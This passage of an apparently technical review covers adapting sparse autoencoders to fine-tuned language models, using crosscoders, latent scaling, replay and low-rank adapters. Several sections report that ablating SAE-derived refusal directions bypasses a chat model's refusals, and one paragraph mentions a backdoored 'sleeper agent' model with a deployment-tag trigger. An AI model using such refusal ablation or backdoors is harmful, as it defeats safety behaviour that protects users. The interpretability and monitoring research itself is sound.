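The best evidence for drift is a causal experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls much of its refusal behaviour. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from the base SAE's decoder vectors, using the features that respond more to harmful than to harmless requests. They selected these features twice, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's, and the two top-64 sets share only five features.

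With 64 features, the chat-selected set reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base-selected set. In the chat model, ablating the chat-selected approximation lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to about 10%, as much as ablating the full refusal direction. Ablating the base-selected approximation lowered it to about 70%. On harmless requests, adding the chat-selected approximation made the model refuse about half the time, compared with under 5% for the base-selected one.

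So the base SAE contains directions that can control a behaviour acquired in chat training, and the base model does not activate the same features on the same requests. This is encouraging for someone who wants to monitor refusals with a base SAE.

The experiment is weaker evidence that refusal consists only of old features. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means that the approximation accounts for about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. That is far more than chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would reach a similarity of about 0.17. But the experiment doesn't show whether other old features could supply the remaining three quarters. The intervention might also work because the approximation resembles the refusal direction, whichever features it is made of. An arbitrary vector with the same similarity would have been a useful control.

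Galichin and colleagues also cite earlier findings that fit their account. Reasoning models often stop and backtrack when an approach fails. According to one of these findings, the base model already has a direction that induces backtracking, and reasoning training amplifies that direction.

### Crosscoders and the features found only in chat models

A frozen base SAE can describe a chat model only in terms of old features, so it is a poor instrument for finding new ones. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both models instead. The crosscoder receives the activations of the base and chat models for the same token and computes a single activation for each feature:

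$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The training loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty, $\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$. If a feature is useful for only one model, training can shrink its decoder vector for the other model to zero. The relative lengths of the two vectors should then show whether a feature is shared or belongs to one model.

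Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and chat-only. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 features of its own, less than half a percent of the total. Most of these were not immediately interpretable.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that features exclusive to one model are active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, so when the dictionary is too small for everything, an exclusive feature has to cover several things to reduce the error enough to be included. They therefore required a small group of features to be shared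 and gave those features a much lower sparsity penalty. After that, most of the exclusive features had a single recognisable meaning.

They also tried the method on a model with a known difference, a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. Crosscoders can evidently find real differences between models, but a feature's absence from the base decoder is weak evidence that the base model lacks it.

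### Many chat-only features were artifacts

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that the sparsity penalty can make a feature seem to exist only in the chat model in two ways.

"Complete shrinkage" happens when a direction is weaker in the base model. Suppose it has strength $f$ in the chat model and $cf$ in the base model, and that the base decoder vector has length $n$. The base model's part of the loss is then

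$$f^2 (c - n)^2 + \lambda f n,$$

which is lowest at $n = c - \lambda/(2f)$, or at zero if that is negative. With $f = 5$ and $\lambda = 4$, a direction that the base model has at 40% of the chat model's strength gets a base decoder vector of length zero.

"Latent decoupling" happens when the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only copy and a chat-only copy. With decoder vectors of length 1, a shared feature adds $f(1 + 1) = 2f$ to the penalty, and the two copies together add $f + f = 2f$. The reconstructions are identical too, so splitting the feature doesn't increase the loss.

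To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they look for the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_i^{\text{base}} \rVert_2^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. On the tokens where the feature is active, a ratio near 0 means only the chat model has the direction, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. To find the cause of a false positive, they fit the crosscoder's output instead of the raw activations. If the cause is complete shrinkage, the missing direction is in the base reconstruction error, and if it is latent decoupling, the direction is in the base reconstruction.

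Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on decoder length. It keeps the largest feature activations across a whole batch, so that about $k$ features are active per token on average. A split feature now takes up two places instead of one, which discourages decoupling. For each pair of models, they counted the features that appeared only in the fine-tuned version, meaning that the other decoder vector was at most a fifth as long, and treated a feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

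| Fine-tuned model | Found with the L1 penalty | False | Found with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, tuned further on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, with further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

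At least half of the apparently new features were false in every row but one, where 49.5% were. In the two narrower fine-tunes, almost all were false. For Gemma 2 2B, the 134 features that BatchTopK found are about 0.2% of a dictionary of 73,728.

That number depends on the cutoff, though. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most lopsided decoders, the error and reconstruction ratios are both below 0.2 for 301 features, below 0.4 for 979, and below 0.6 for 2,035. There is no sharp boundary between a new feature and an old one that has become much stronger.

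### What survived

The 134 features are easy to interpret. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, others to stereotypes, to false statements by the user, or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the 134 activate mainly on the markup that separates conversation turns.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether such features affect behaviour. They added the chat-side contributions of a set of features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They tested the 3,176 most lopsided BatchTopK features. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed only 6%.

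Using all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over the full response. But over the full response, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did. Much of what chat training changed is therefore missing from both the shared and the chat-only features.

BatchTopK may also miss some new features. It selects a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model, for a total of 1.2, over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 on one. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but the extra ones showed decoupling, so the number that passed latent scaling did not grow.

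*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) does more to address the bias for narrow fine-tunes, where the differences are small compared with everything the models share. It reserves some features for what fine-tuning changed and trains them to predict the difference between the two models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likewise divides the dictionary in advance into shared features and features exclusive to each model. These designs should be better at finding new features, and they make the zero counts for the medical and reasoning models look less conclusive. But because the designer chooses the number of exclusive features, that number isn't evidence of how many the model learned.

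### Stable activations, unstable features

The base SAE itself can give a very different impression of fine-tuning from the activations it reads. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and compared them with the starting model on about 100 held-out examples per task (13 for tool calling). The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the study covers a second round of tuning. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope 2 and were trained on that same starting model. The table shows cosine similarities before and after fine-tuning, with an SAE of 262,144 features:

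| Task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(For logical inference at layer 22, the paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557.) The similarity of the SAE features at layer 22 dropped quickly, reaching 0.740 after 400 of the 2,000 inference examples.

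The greater change in late layers fits a result from a much larger model, OLMo2-32B. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that CKA, a measure of representational similarity, stays above 0.98 through layer 56. Such high scores are reassuring only if CKA picks up the differences that matter to an SAE, and it might miss them for several reasons.

Activations often share a large component that is the same on every token. For example, if fine-tuning changes an activation from $(10, 2, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 2)$, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, as in Chopra's late-layer result for logical inference. But an SAE subtracts a learned bias. If that bias is $(10, 0, 0)$, the remaining vectors are $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$, which activate different features, so the similarity of the feature activations is zero. Chopra doesn't report similarities with the mean removed,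 so we don't know how much of the gap the shared component explains.

The SAE can also exaggerate a change. JumpReLU features turn off abruptly below their thresholds, and a wide dictionary contains many features with nearly the same direction. If a small shift in an activation replaces one feature with a close neighbour, the feature similarity drops as much as if the two were unrelated. Chopra is right that any change in the features reflects a real change in the model, because the SAE is frozen, but the size of the feature change doesn't measure how much the meaning changed. As with the intersection ratio, a random disturbance of equal size to the activations would provide the missing baseline.

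Chopra also found that a single direction accounts for between 68% and 89% of the variance in the change at layer 7, depending on the task, while the leading direction at layer 22 accounts for only 17% to 33%. This suggests that a simple correction might work well in early layers and less well in late ones. However, a few tokens with very large activations could produce a dominant direction alone, and Chopra does not describe excluding them.

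His claim that safety training acts unusually early in the network is less convincing. He bases it on finding 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method takes the top ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these counts show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### How drift can look like a new feature

Much of the disagreement arises because the two tools describe the same event differently. In the earlier example, a direction $d$ represents legal language, and the chat model also uses $d$ just before it declines a request. On those tokens, the chat activation contains $5d$ and the base activation contains no $d$.

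A frozen base SAE has one feature for $d$, and after fine-tuning that feature also activates before refusals, which is feature drift. A crosscoder can't represent this change with one feature, because each of its features has a single activation for both models on a given token. It needs one shared feature for $d$ on legal text and another, with a base decoder vector of zero, for $d$ before refusals. The second feature is chat-only even though the base model already uses $d$.

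Latent scaling doesn't detect this because it fits the base activations only on tokens where the feature is active, and the base model does lack $d$ on those tokens. Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot separate new features from old ones with shifted activation patterns. The same happened in the toy model by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues when they changed only how often features were active in both models together. The features that rarely coincided were classified as exclusive to one model.

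This seems to happen in real models. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, that have nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features activate mainly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent some concepts identically but use them in different places.

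The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are harder to explain as drift. None comes that close to the direction of any shared or base-only feature, so they are not copies of single old features, but they could be combinations of several. Refusal may be an example. It needed dozens of the base SAE's features in Galichin and colleagues' experiment, while the crosscoder has individual features for particular kinds of refusal. The studies used different layers (15 and 13), and nobody has checked whether those crosscoder features can be built from the base SAE's directions.

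For adapting an SAE, it may not matter much whether such a combination counts as new. If the chat model regularly uses 30 old features together, a sparse dictionary does better with one entry for the combination, which people will also find easier to label and monitor. If the model combines only two or three old features at a time, they can stay as they are.

Some old directions also seem to rotate. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared features have base and chat decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% do. The two crosscoders learned from the same activations, so part of the apparent rotation must come from the training method. Where a feature has really rotated, its decoder vector needs to be corrected, and relabeling the feature or adding a new entry doesn't do that.

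## How is a base SAE fine-tuned on the changed model, and how much data does it need?

The most direct way to adapt a base SAE is to keep training it on activations from the fine-tuned model. This can update all of its weights, so one run can shift thresholds, rotate decoder directions and replace features that are no longer useful. When Kissane and colleagues did this on Mistral-7B, 5 million tokens were enough to come close to the chat SAE they trained from scratch on 800 million. However, most of the gain was on the outlier tokens, and nobody knows yet how many tokens an SAE needs to learn features for new behaviour.

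### The procedure

Training uses activations from the fine-tuned model, taken at the layer the base SAE was trained on. The language model runs only forward passes, and its weights stay fixed. Activations from neighbouring tokens are similar, so researchers usually shuffle them before forming batches.

The activations then have to match the scale of the SAE's original training data. Kissane and colleagues closely followed a recipe from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which multiplies all activations by one constant $c$ so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$. A given sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ then has about the same effect on any model. After training, dividing the SAE's biases and thresholds by $c$ gives an SAE that accepts raw activations. The Gemma Scope SAEs come in this form, so anyone who resumes training them needs to undo the conversion first. If raw activations are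 ten times as long as the scaled ones, the squared error grows by a factor of 100 and an L1 penalty by only 10, so the same $\lambda$ is effectively ten times weaker. Keeping the old constant seems safer than computing a new one, since a few very large activations can distort an average.

Fine-tuning starts from a copy of all the base SAE's weights, whereas training from scratch starts with random decoder directions. Anthropic's default learning rate is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, falling linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. When training from scratch, Anthropic also raises the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of steps. This warm-up makes little sense for an SAE that is already sparse, because extra features could become active while the penalty is low and would then have to be removed as it rises.

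SAEs without an L1 penalty need a different setting for sparsity. For their JumpReLU SAEs, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use a penalty that aims at a chosen number of active features, $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

This is convenient for adaptation because the base and adapted SAEs can have the same L0, which makes it fair to compare their errors.

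After training, a small held-out sample is enough to check L0 and the reconstruction error, but counting dead features takes more data. Anthropic calls a feature dead if it has not activated for 10 million samples, which is twice the length of the whole Mistral run. A feature that never activates during adaptation may represent a subject that the new text doesn't mention. Resampling, a common fix that replaces inactive features with new ones, would then delete a feature that still works.

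### Five million tokens on Mistral-7B

Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned their layer-16 base SAE with the same learning rate and $\lambda$ as in its original training. The learning rate rose linearly over the first 5% of the run and fell to zero over the last 20%, while $\lambda$ stayed constant. They also cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256, so the run made about 19,500 updates, a tenth as many as training from scratch, with 1/160 of the tokens. These settings were their first attempt on Mistral, and they suspected tuning would improve the result.

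On the chat model, with no tokens left out, the three SAEs compare as follows:

| SAE | L0 | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 98.38% | 32.2% | 724,350 |
| Base, fine-tuned on 5 million tokens | 86 | 0.11 | 98.75% | 65.4% | 1,189 |
| Chat, trained from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.4% | 1,054 |

Fine-tuning closed about 59% of the gap in loss recovered between the base SAE and the chat SAE. The fine-tuned SAE still has 13% more squared error than the chat SAE, but it uses 15% fewer features per token (L0), so the two might be closer at equal L0. Kissane and colleagues count the lower L0 as an advantage, but it is a weak one on its own because L0 can be unstable. Anthropic has seen L0 fall by 30% between training setups whose squared error and L1 penalty differed by less than 1%.

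The improvement in the loss gap seems to come almost entirely from the outlier tokens. Without those tokens, the unchanged base SAE already had a gap of only 0.10 nats. Fine-tuning also improved reconstruction on ordinary tokens, where the unchanged SAE had a squared error of 1,327 with 126 active features. It removed about half of the excess error over the chat SAE while using 40 fewer features.

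Outliers make up 0.22% of tokens, so the run contained only about 11,000 of them. That was probably enough because each outlier began with a squared error around 250,000 times that of an ordinary token, so it strongly influenced the early updates. A rare concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens would have only 50 examples in a run of this length, each with an ordinary error and therefore much less influence.

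The 5 million fine-tuning tokens and the test text all came from the Pile. Kissane and colleagues did not fine-tune on conversations, and they did not check whether the fine-tuned features were as interpretable as those of the chat SAE. They report no attempt to repair the failed base SAE for Gemma v1 2B. They give results only for 5 million tokens, so we can't tell whether 1 million would have done as well or whether 50 million would have matched the chat SAE.

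### Has later work confirmed it?

McDougall and colleagues have since used this method for a much larger release, Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They took every SAE for a pretrained model and fine-tuned it to make a counterpart for the instruction-tuned version. They report that this speeds up convergence, makes sparsity easier to control and allows direct comparison between the two SAEs.

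They give no figures for these benefits, so the release is better evidence that the method is practical than evidence that it matches training from scratch. They also write that this kind of transfer keeps the features interpretable, citing Mistral work by Kissane and colleagues, who say they did not evaluate interpretability.

The Gemma Scope 2 release also doesn't show that the 5 million tokens used in the Mistral run are enough. Its general training schedule raises the sparsity penalty over the first 50,000 steps, with 4,096 activations in each. If the fine-tuning runs kept that schedule, the warmup alone took 205 million tokens, about 40 times as many as the whole Mistral run.

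### Which text should the SAE train on?

For the instruction-tuned SAEs, McDougall and colleagues changed the text as well as the model. They took user prompts from two public conversation datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma model generate its own responses.

Good evidence supports training on conversations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs from scratch for the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other on 400 million from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with both datasets wrapped in chat markup and all other settings identical.

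| Training text | Test text | L0 | Loss gap (nats) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Web | Conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |
| Conversations | Web | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |

On conversations, the conversation SAE scores only moderately better than the web SAE on the general measures, but the two differ much more in how they represent refusal. The researchers computed a refusal direction from the average difference in activations between 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The web SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate this direction better than the conversation SAE did with one. The researchers also ablated the closest feature from each SAE while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Ablating the conversation SAE's feature bypassed refusals more effectively than ablating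 the web SAE's, and slightly more effectively than ablating the refusal direction itself.

The conversation SAE has a feature that activates mostly at the end of a harmful request. The closest feature in the web SAE seems to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for an SAE with 32,768 features to learn a separate feature for them.

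The training text mattered more than the model for reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. This fits Galichin and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar text hurt the base SAEs more than the change of model did. Training on instructions without responses also gave better results than the web-text SAE, using a quarter as many tokens.

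So Mistral's SAE probably learned little about refusal from the 5 million Pile tokens, however good its scores were. The Qwen results come from one small model, with one training run per dataset, and every SAE was trained from scratch. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* leaves open whether fine-tuning an existing SAE on conversations brings the same benefit with fewer tokens, which is the most useful thing still to learn for planning an adaptation.

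It is also unclear how much the source of the responses matters. The responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many models. This could hardly affect the refusal test, which uses only instructions, but it might matter for behaviour that appears while the model writes, such as backtracking. For that kind of behaviour, the model's own responses are the safer choice because the SAE will have to describe them.

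### Forgetting, and how replay counters it

Training only on conversations makes an SAE worse on web text, where the conversation SAE's loss gap is more than twice the web SAE's (last row of the table). An adapted SAE starts with features for web text but can lose them during such training.

A ReLU feature gets no gradient from a token on which it is inactive, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights of features that the new text never activates, though it can still change the decoder bias, which all features share. Forgetting is mostly a risk for features that the new text activates occasionally or with a different meaning.

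Adam, the usual optimiser, makes rare features particularly easy to disturb because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If a feature has been silent for thousands of steps, that size is close to zero, so a single active batch moves the feature a long way even if the error was small. With Anthropic's default settings, the batch moves each weight by a total of about $5 \times 10^{-5} / \sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.0016$. A decoder direction in Mistral-7B has 4,096 weights, so it moves about 0.10, which is a tenth of its length if it has length 1.

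Replay reduces forgetting by mixing old data into the new training set. If a share $r$ of the samples is old, the average loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}.$$

Suppose a feature's best decoder direction is $(1, 0)$ on the old data and $(0.6, 0.8)$ on the new data. Without replay, training moves it all the way to the new direction, whose cosine similarity with the old one is 0.60. With $r = 0.2$, and the feature equally common and equally strong in both datasets, the best compromise is $(0.68, 0.64)$, which raises the similarity to 0.73. If the feature is ten times as common in the old data as in the new, the similarity rises to 0.97. Replay therefore best protects features that are common in the old data and rare in the new data.

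When the model has changed too, "old data" can mean either the old text run through the fine-tuned model or the base model's original activations. Training the SAE on the first preserves features for general text while letting them follow changes in the model. Training it on the second also keeps it usable on the base model, but it then has to compromise wherever the two models differ.

### Updating only the decoder

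Freezing the encoder is a stricter protection. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine it with replay in SAEs that learn from the difference between an image generator's activations on a harmful prompt and on a safe rewrite of it. They first trained the SAEs on six categories of harm, such as violence and hate, and then adapted the decoder to a seventh category, sexual content. They used 64 or 256 samples of the new category, drew a fifth of the training mix from the old categories, and made one pass at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

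With the encoder frozen, any given activation produces the same features at the same strengths as before, so fitting the decoder to reconstruct activations is a linear regression:

$$\min_{W_{\text{dec}},\, b_{\text{dec}}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}} f(x) - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2$$

This can correct a direction that fine-tuning has rotated, but it can't stop a feature from activating in the wrong places. It would not have reduced the number of features, about 20,000, that each outlier in Mistral's chat version activates. It also can't add a missing direction that no encoder row responds to, as with the activation $(0, -5)$ in the toy SAE.

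Xue and colleagues used the SAEs to steer the image model FLUX.1 Dev away from harmful images. The table gives the percentage of generated images that automatic classifiers judged unsafe, before and after adapting the decoder:

| SAE position | Sexual content, before | After | All seven categories, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 13.93 | 12.94 | 19.74 | 20.51 |
| Middle of the image model | 16.17 | 11.79 | 24.25 | 18.93 |
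| Late in the image model | 15.88 | 14.69 | 21.76 | 24.40 |

In the middle of the model, adapting the SAE improved results on the new category and on harmful content overall. At the late position, results on the new category improved but the overall rate got worse, so the SAE must have become less effective on the old categories despite replay. The text encoder had a milder version of the same problem.

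These results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned language models, because the experiments changed the prompts given to an image model and not the model itself. The main component tests remove either the whole transfer step or the procedure for choosing a position, so they don't show how much replay and the frozen encoder each contribute.

### Moving the whole dictionary with an affine map

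An affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus an offset, can adjust all the features together before any further SAE training. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used such maps to move SAEs from a smaller model A to a larger model B of the same family. They ran the same text through both models and learned a map in each direction:

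$$x_B \approx P_{\uparrow} x_A + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad x_A \approx P_{\downarrow} x_B + b_{\downarrow}$$

To use A's SAE on model B, one maps the activation down to A, applies the SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a new SAE with the weights

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}} P_{\downarrow}, \quad b_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}} b_{\downarrow} + b_{\text{enc}}, \quad W_{\text{dec}}' = P_{\uparrow} W_{\text{dec}}, \quad b_{\text{dec}}' = P_{\uparrow} b_{\text{dec}} + b_{\uparrow}.$$

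Without more training, the SAEs moved from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B were mediocre, with an FVU between 0.21 and 0.42. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the moved features can cover only part of the larger model's activation space.

The moved weights were more useful as a starting point. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, some from random weights and some from weights moved from Pythia-70M. The SAEs that started from moved weights needed 30% to 50% less compute to explain around 90% of the variance, counting the compute for learning the maps but not for producing the activations. For small SAEs, learning the maps took more compute than it saved.

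A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of dimensions, so the limit on coverage doesn't apply, and leaving the activations unchanged is a good first guess for both maps. An affine map could correct a change that affects the whole dictionary, such as a rotation or a shift in the mean, but it can't correct one feature independently of its neighbours.

Fine-tuning also poses a problem for the downward map $P_{\downarrow}$, which learns to predict the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's. If the chat model adds a refusal direction on tokens where the base model has no similar direction, the best prediction largely leaves it out. The moved SAE would then be worst at representing what fine-tuning had added, and further training could restore the refusal direction only with text that contains refusals. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of models of different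 sizes, so how serious this problem is in practice remains to be measured.

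## Can a low-rank adapter on the SAE replace updating all its weights?

No study published by October 2026 appears to compare a low-rank adapter on the SAE with full fine-tuning of the base SAE, or with an SAE trained from scratch, on the same fine-tuned model. The evidence is therefore indirect. Linear algebra shows which corrections a low-rank adapter can make, Karvonen tried such adapters on a model that had not changed, and a few studies measured how many directions fine-tuning shifts. On this evidence, a small adapter has a good chance of working in early layers, where most of the shift can lie along a single direction. There is less reason to expect it to work in late layers.

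### Which corrections have low rank?

An SAE-side adapter freezes both matrices of the base SAE and trains a low-rank update to each:

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}} + B_e A_e, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = W_{\text{dec}} + B_d A_d$$

For an SAE with $M$ features on activations of width $n$, $B_e$ has size $M \times r$, $A_e$ has size $r \times n$, $B_d$ has size $n \times r$ and $A_d$ has size $r \times M$. (LoRA's scaling constant is left out here, since $B$ can absorb it.) For a single feature $i$, with encoder row $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the update is

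$$w_i' = w_i + \sum_{k=1}^{r} (B_e)_{ik}\, a_k, \qquad d_i' = d_i + \sum_{k=1}^{r} (A_d)_{ki}\, b_k,$$

where $a_k$ are the rows of $A_e$ and $b_k$ the columns of $B_d$. Each feature has its own $r$ coefficients, but all 65,536 features, say, share the same $r$ directions.

Such an update can correct a distortion that affects the whole dictionary. Suppose fine-tuning turns every activation $x$ into $x + UV^\top x$, where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ columns each. The fine-tuned model then reads $r$ numbers off the old activation and adds something in $r$ directions. The formulas of Chen and colleagues for moving an SAE through an affine map give the exact correction:

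$$\Delta W_{\text{dec}} = U V^\top W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{enc}} = -\,W_{\text{enc}}\, U\, (I + V^\top U)^{-1}\, V^\top$$

The new decoder applies the distortion and the new encoder undoes it. Both updates have rank at most $r$, however large the dictionary is. (The inverse exists unless fine-tuning maps different activations to the same one, and the decoder bias goes through the same map as the decoder directions.)

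A rank-$r$ adapter can also rewrite $r$ features completely and leave the others alone, using one component for each feature. At rank 16, that is 16 features out of 65,536, and the adapter needs far more parameters than the features themselves contain. Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder to find 134 chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B. Rewriting that many features independently could take a rank of 134 and 18 million parameters, but their encoder rows and decoder directions contain only about 617,000. If we know which features need to change, training just those requires fewer parameters.

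A low-rank adapter cannot correct for a rotation of the whole activation space. If fine-tuning replaces $x$ with $Rx$, the encoder has to change by $W_{\text{enc}}(R^\top - I)$. This matrix has rank 2 if the rotation is within one plane, but if the rotation moves every direction, it has full rank, which is 2,304 for a model with 2,304-dimensional activations. If the rotation turns every plane by the same angle and the encoder rows point evenly in all directions, a rank-16 update captures $16/2{,}304$, or 0.7%, of the squared change in the weights.

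Thousands of features that each change differently are about as bad for a low-rank adapter. If the changes to 65,536 encoder rows are independent and random, the squared singular values of the change (the strengths of its separate components) lie between about $(256 - 48)^2$ and $(256 + 48)^2$, where 256 and 48 are the square roots of 65,536 and 2,304. The 16 largest add up to about 1% of the total.

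These percentages measure changes in weights and could understate how well an adapter improves reconstruction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and training will use the adapter's rank where the error is largest. An adapter that captures a small part of the change in weights might still remove much of the error, as long as the part it misses rarely matters on real text.

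### A rank of one in three dimensions

Suppose an SAE's dictionary has the directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ and $d_4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the biases are zero, and TopK keeps one feature. The SAE represents the activation $(3, 4, 0)$ exactly, as five times $d_4$.

Fine-tuning now adds half of each activation's first coordinate to its third. The activation becomes $(3, 4, 1.5)$, and the base SAE still returns $(3, 4, 0)$. A rank-one decoder update repairs this:

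$$\Delta W_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns $d_1$ into $(1, 0, 0.5)$ and $d_4$ into $(0.6, 0.8, 0.3)$. The two features move along the same direction by different amounts. Five times the new $d_4$ is $(3, 4, 1.5)$.

The encoder also needs a correction. On the base activation $(4, 0, 3)$, the first feature scores 4 and the third scores 3, so the SAE selects the first. Fine-tuning changes the activation to $(4, 0, 5)$, which raises the third feature's score to 5, so the SAE selects the third instead. A rank-one update to the encoder changes its third row from $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(-0.5, 0, 1)$. This lowers the third feature's score back to 3, and the SAE again selects the first feature, which is the correct one.

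A rank-one update cannot correct for a quarter turn in the plane of the first two coordinates. The turn moves $d_1$ to $(0, 1, 0)$, a change of $(-1, 1, 0)$, and $d_2$ to $(-1, 0, 0)$, a change of $(-1, -1, 0)$. A rank-one update that corrects $d_1$ can move $d_2$ only along $(-1, 1, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the change $d_2$ needs and so brings it no closer to its target. A rank-two update can correct every feature in the plane. But if $d_1$ drifts towards the second axis, $d_2$ towards the third and $d_3$ towards the first, the update needs full rank, which is three here, so a low-rank adapter saves nothing.

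### Sharing directions affects forgetting

Full fine-tuning doesn't change features that never activate on the new text, but an adapter with LoRA's usual initialisation changes their decoder directions. LoRA starts $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. In the decoder's adapter, $A_d$ holds each feature's coefficients for the shared directions in $B_d$, so as soon as training changes $B_d$, every feature's decoder direction moves a little.

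Swapping the initialisation, so that $A_d$ starts at zero and $B_d$ at random values, solves this. A feature that never activates then keeps coefficients of zero, and its decoder vector does not change. The encoder already has this property because its per-feature coefficients are in $B_e$, which starts at zero. But once a rare feature has activated and gained nonzero coefficients, later changes to the shared directions keep changing its decoder vector even while the feature is inactive.

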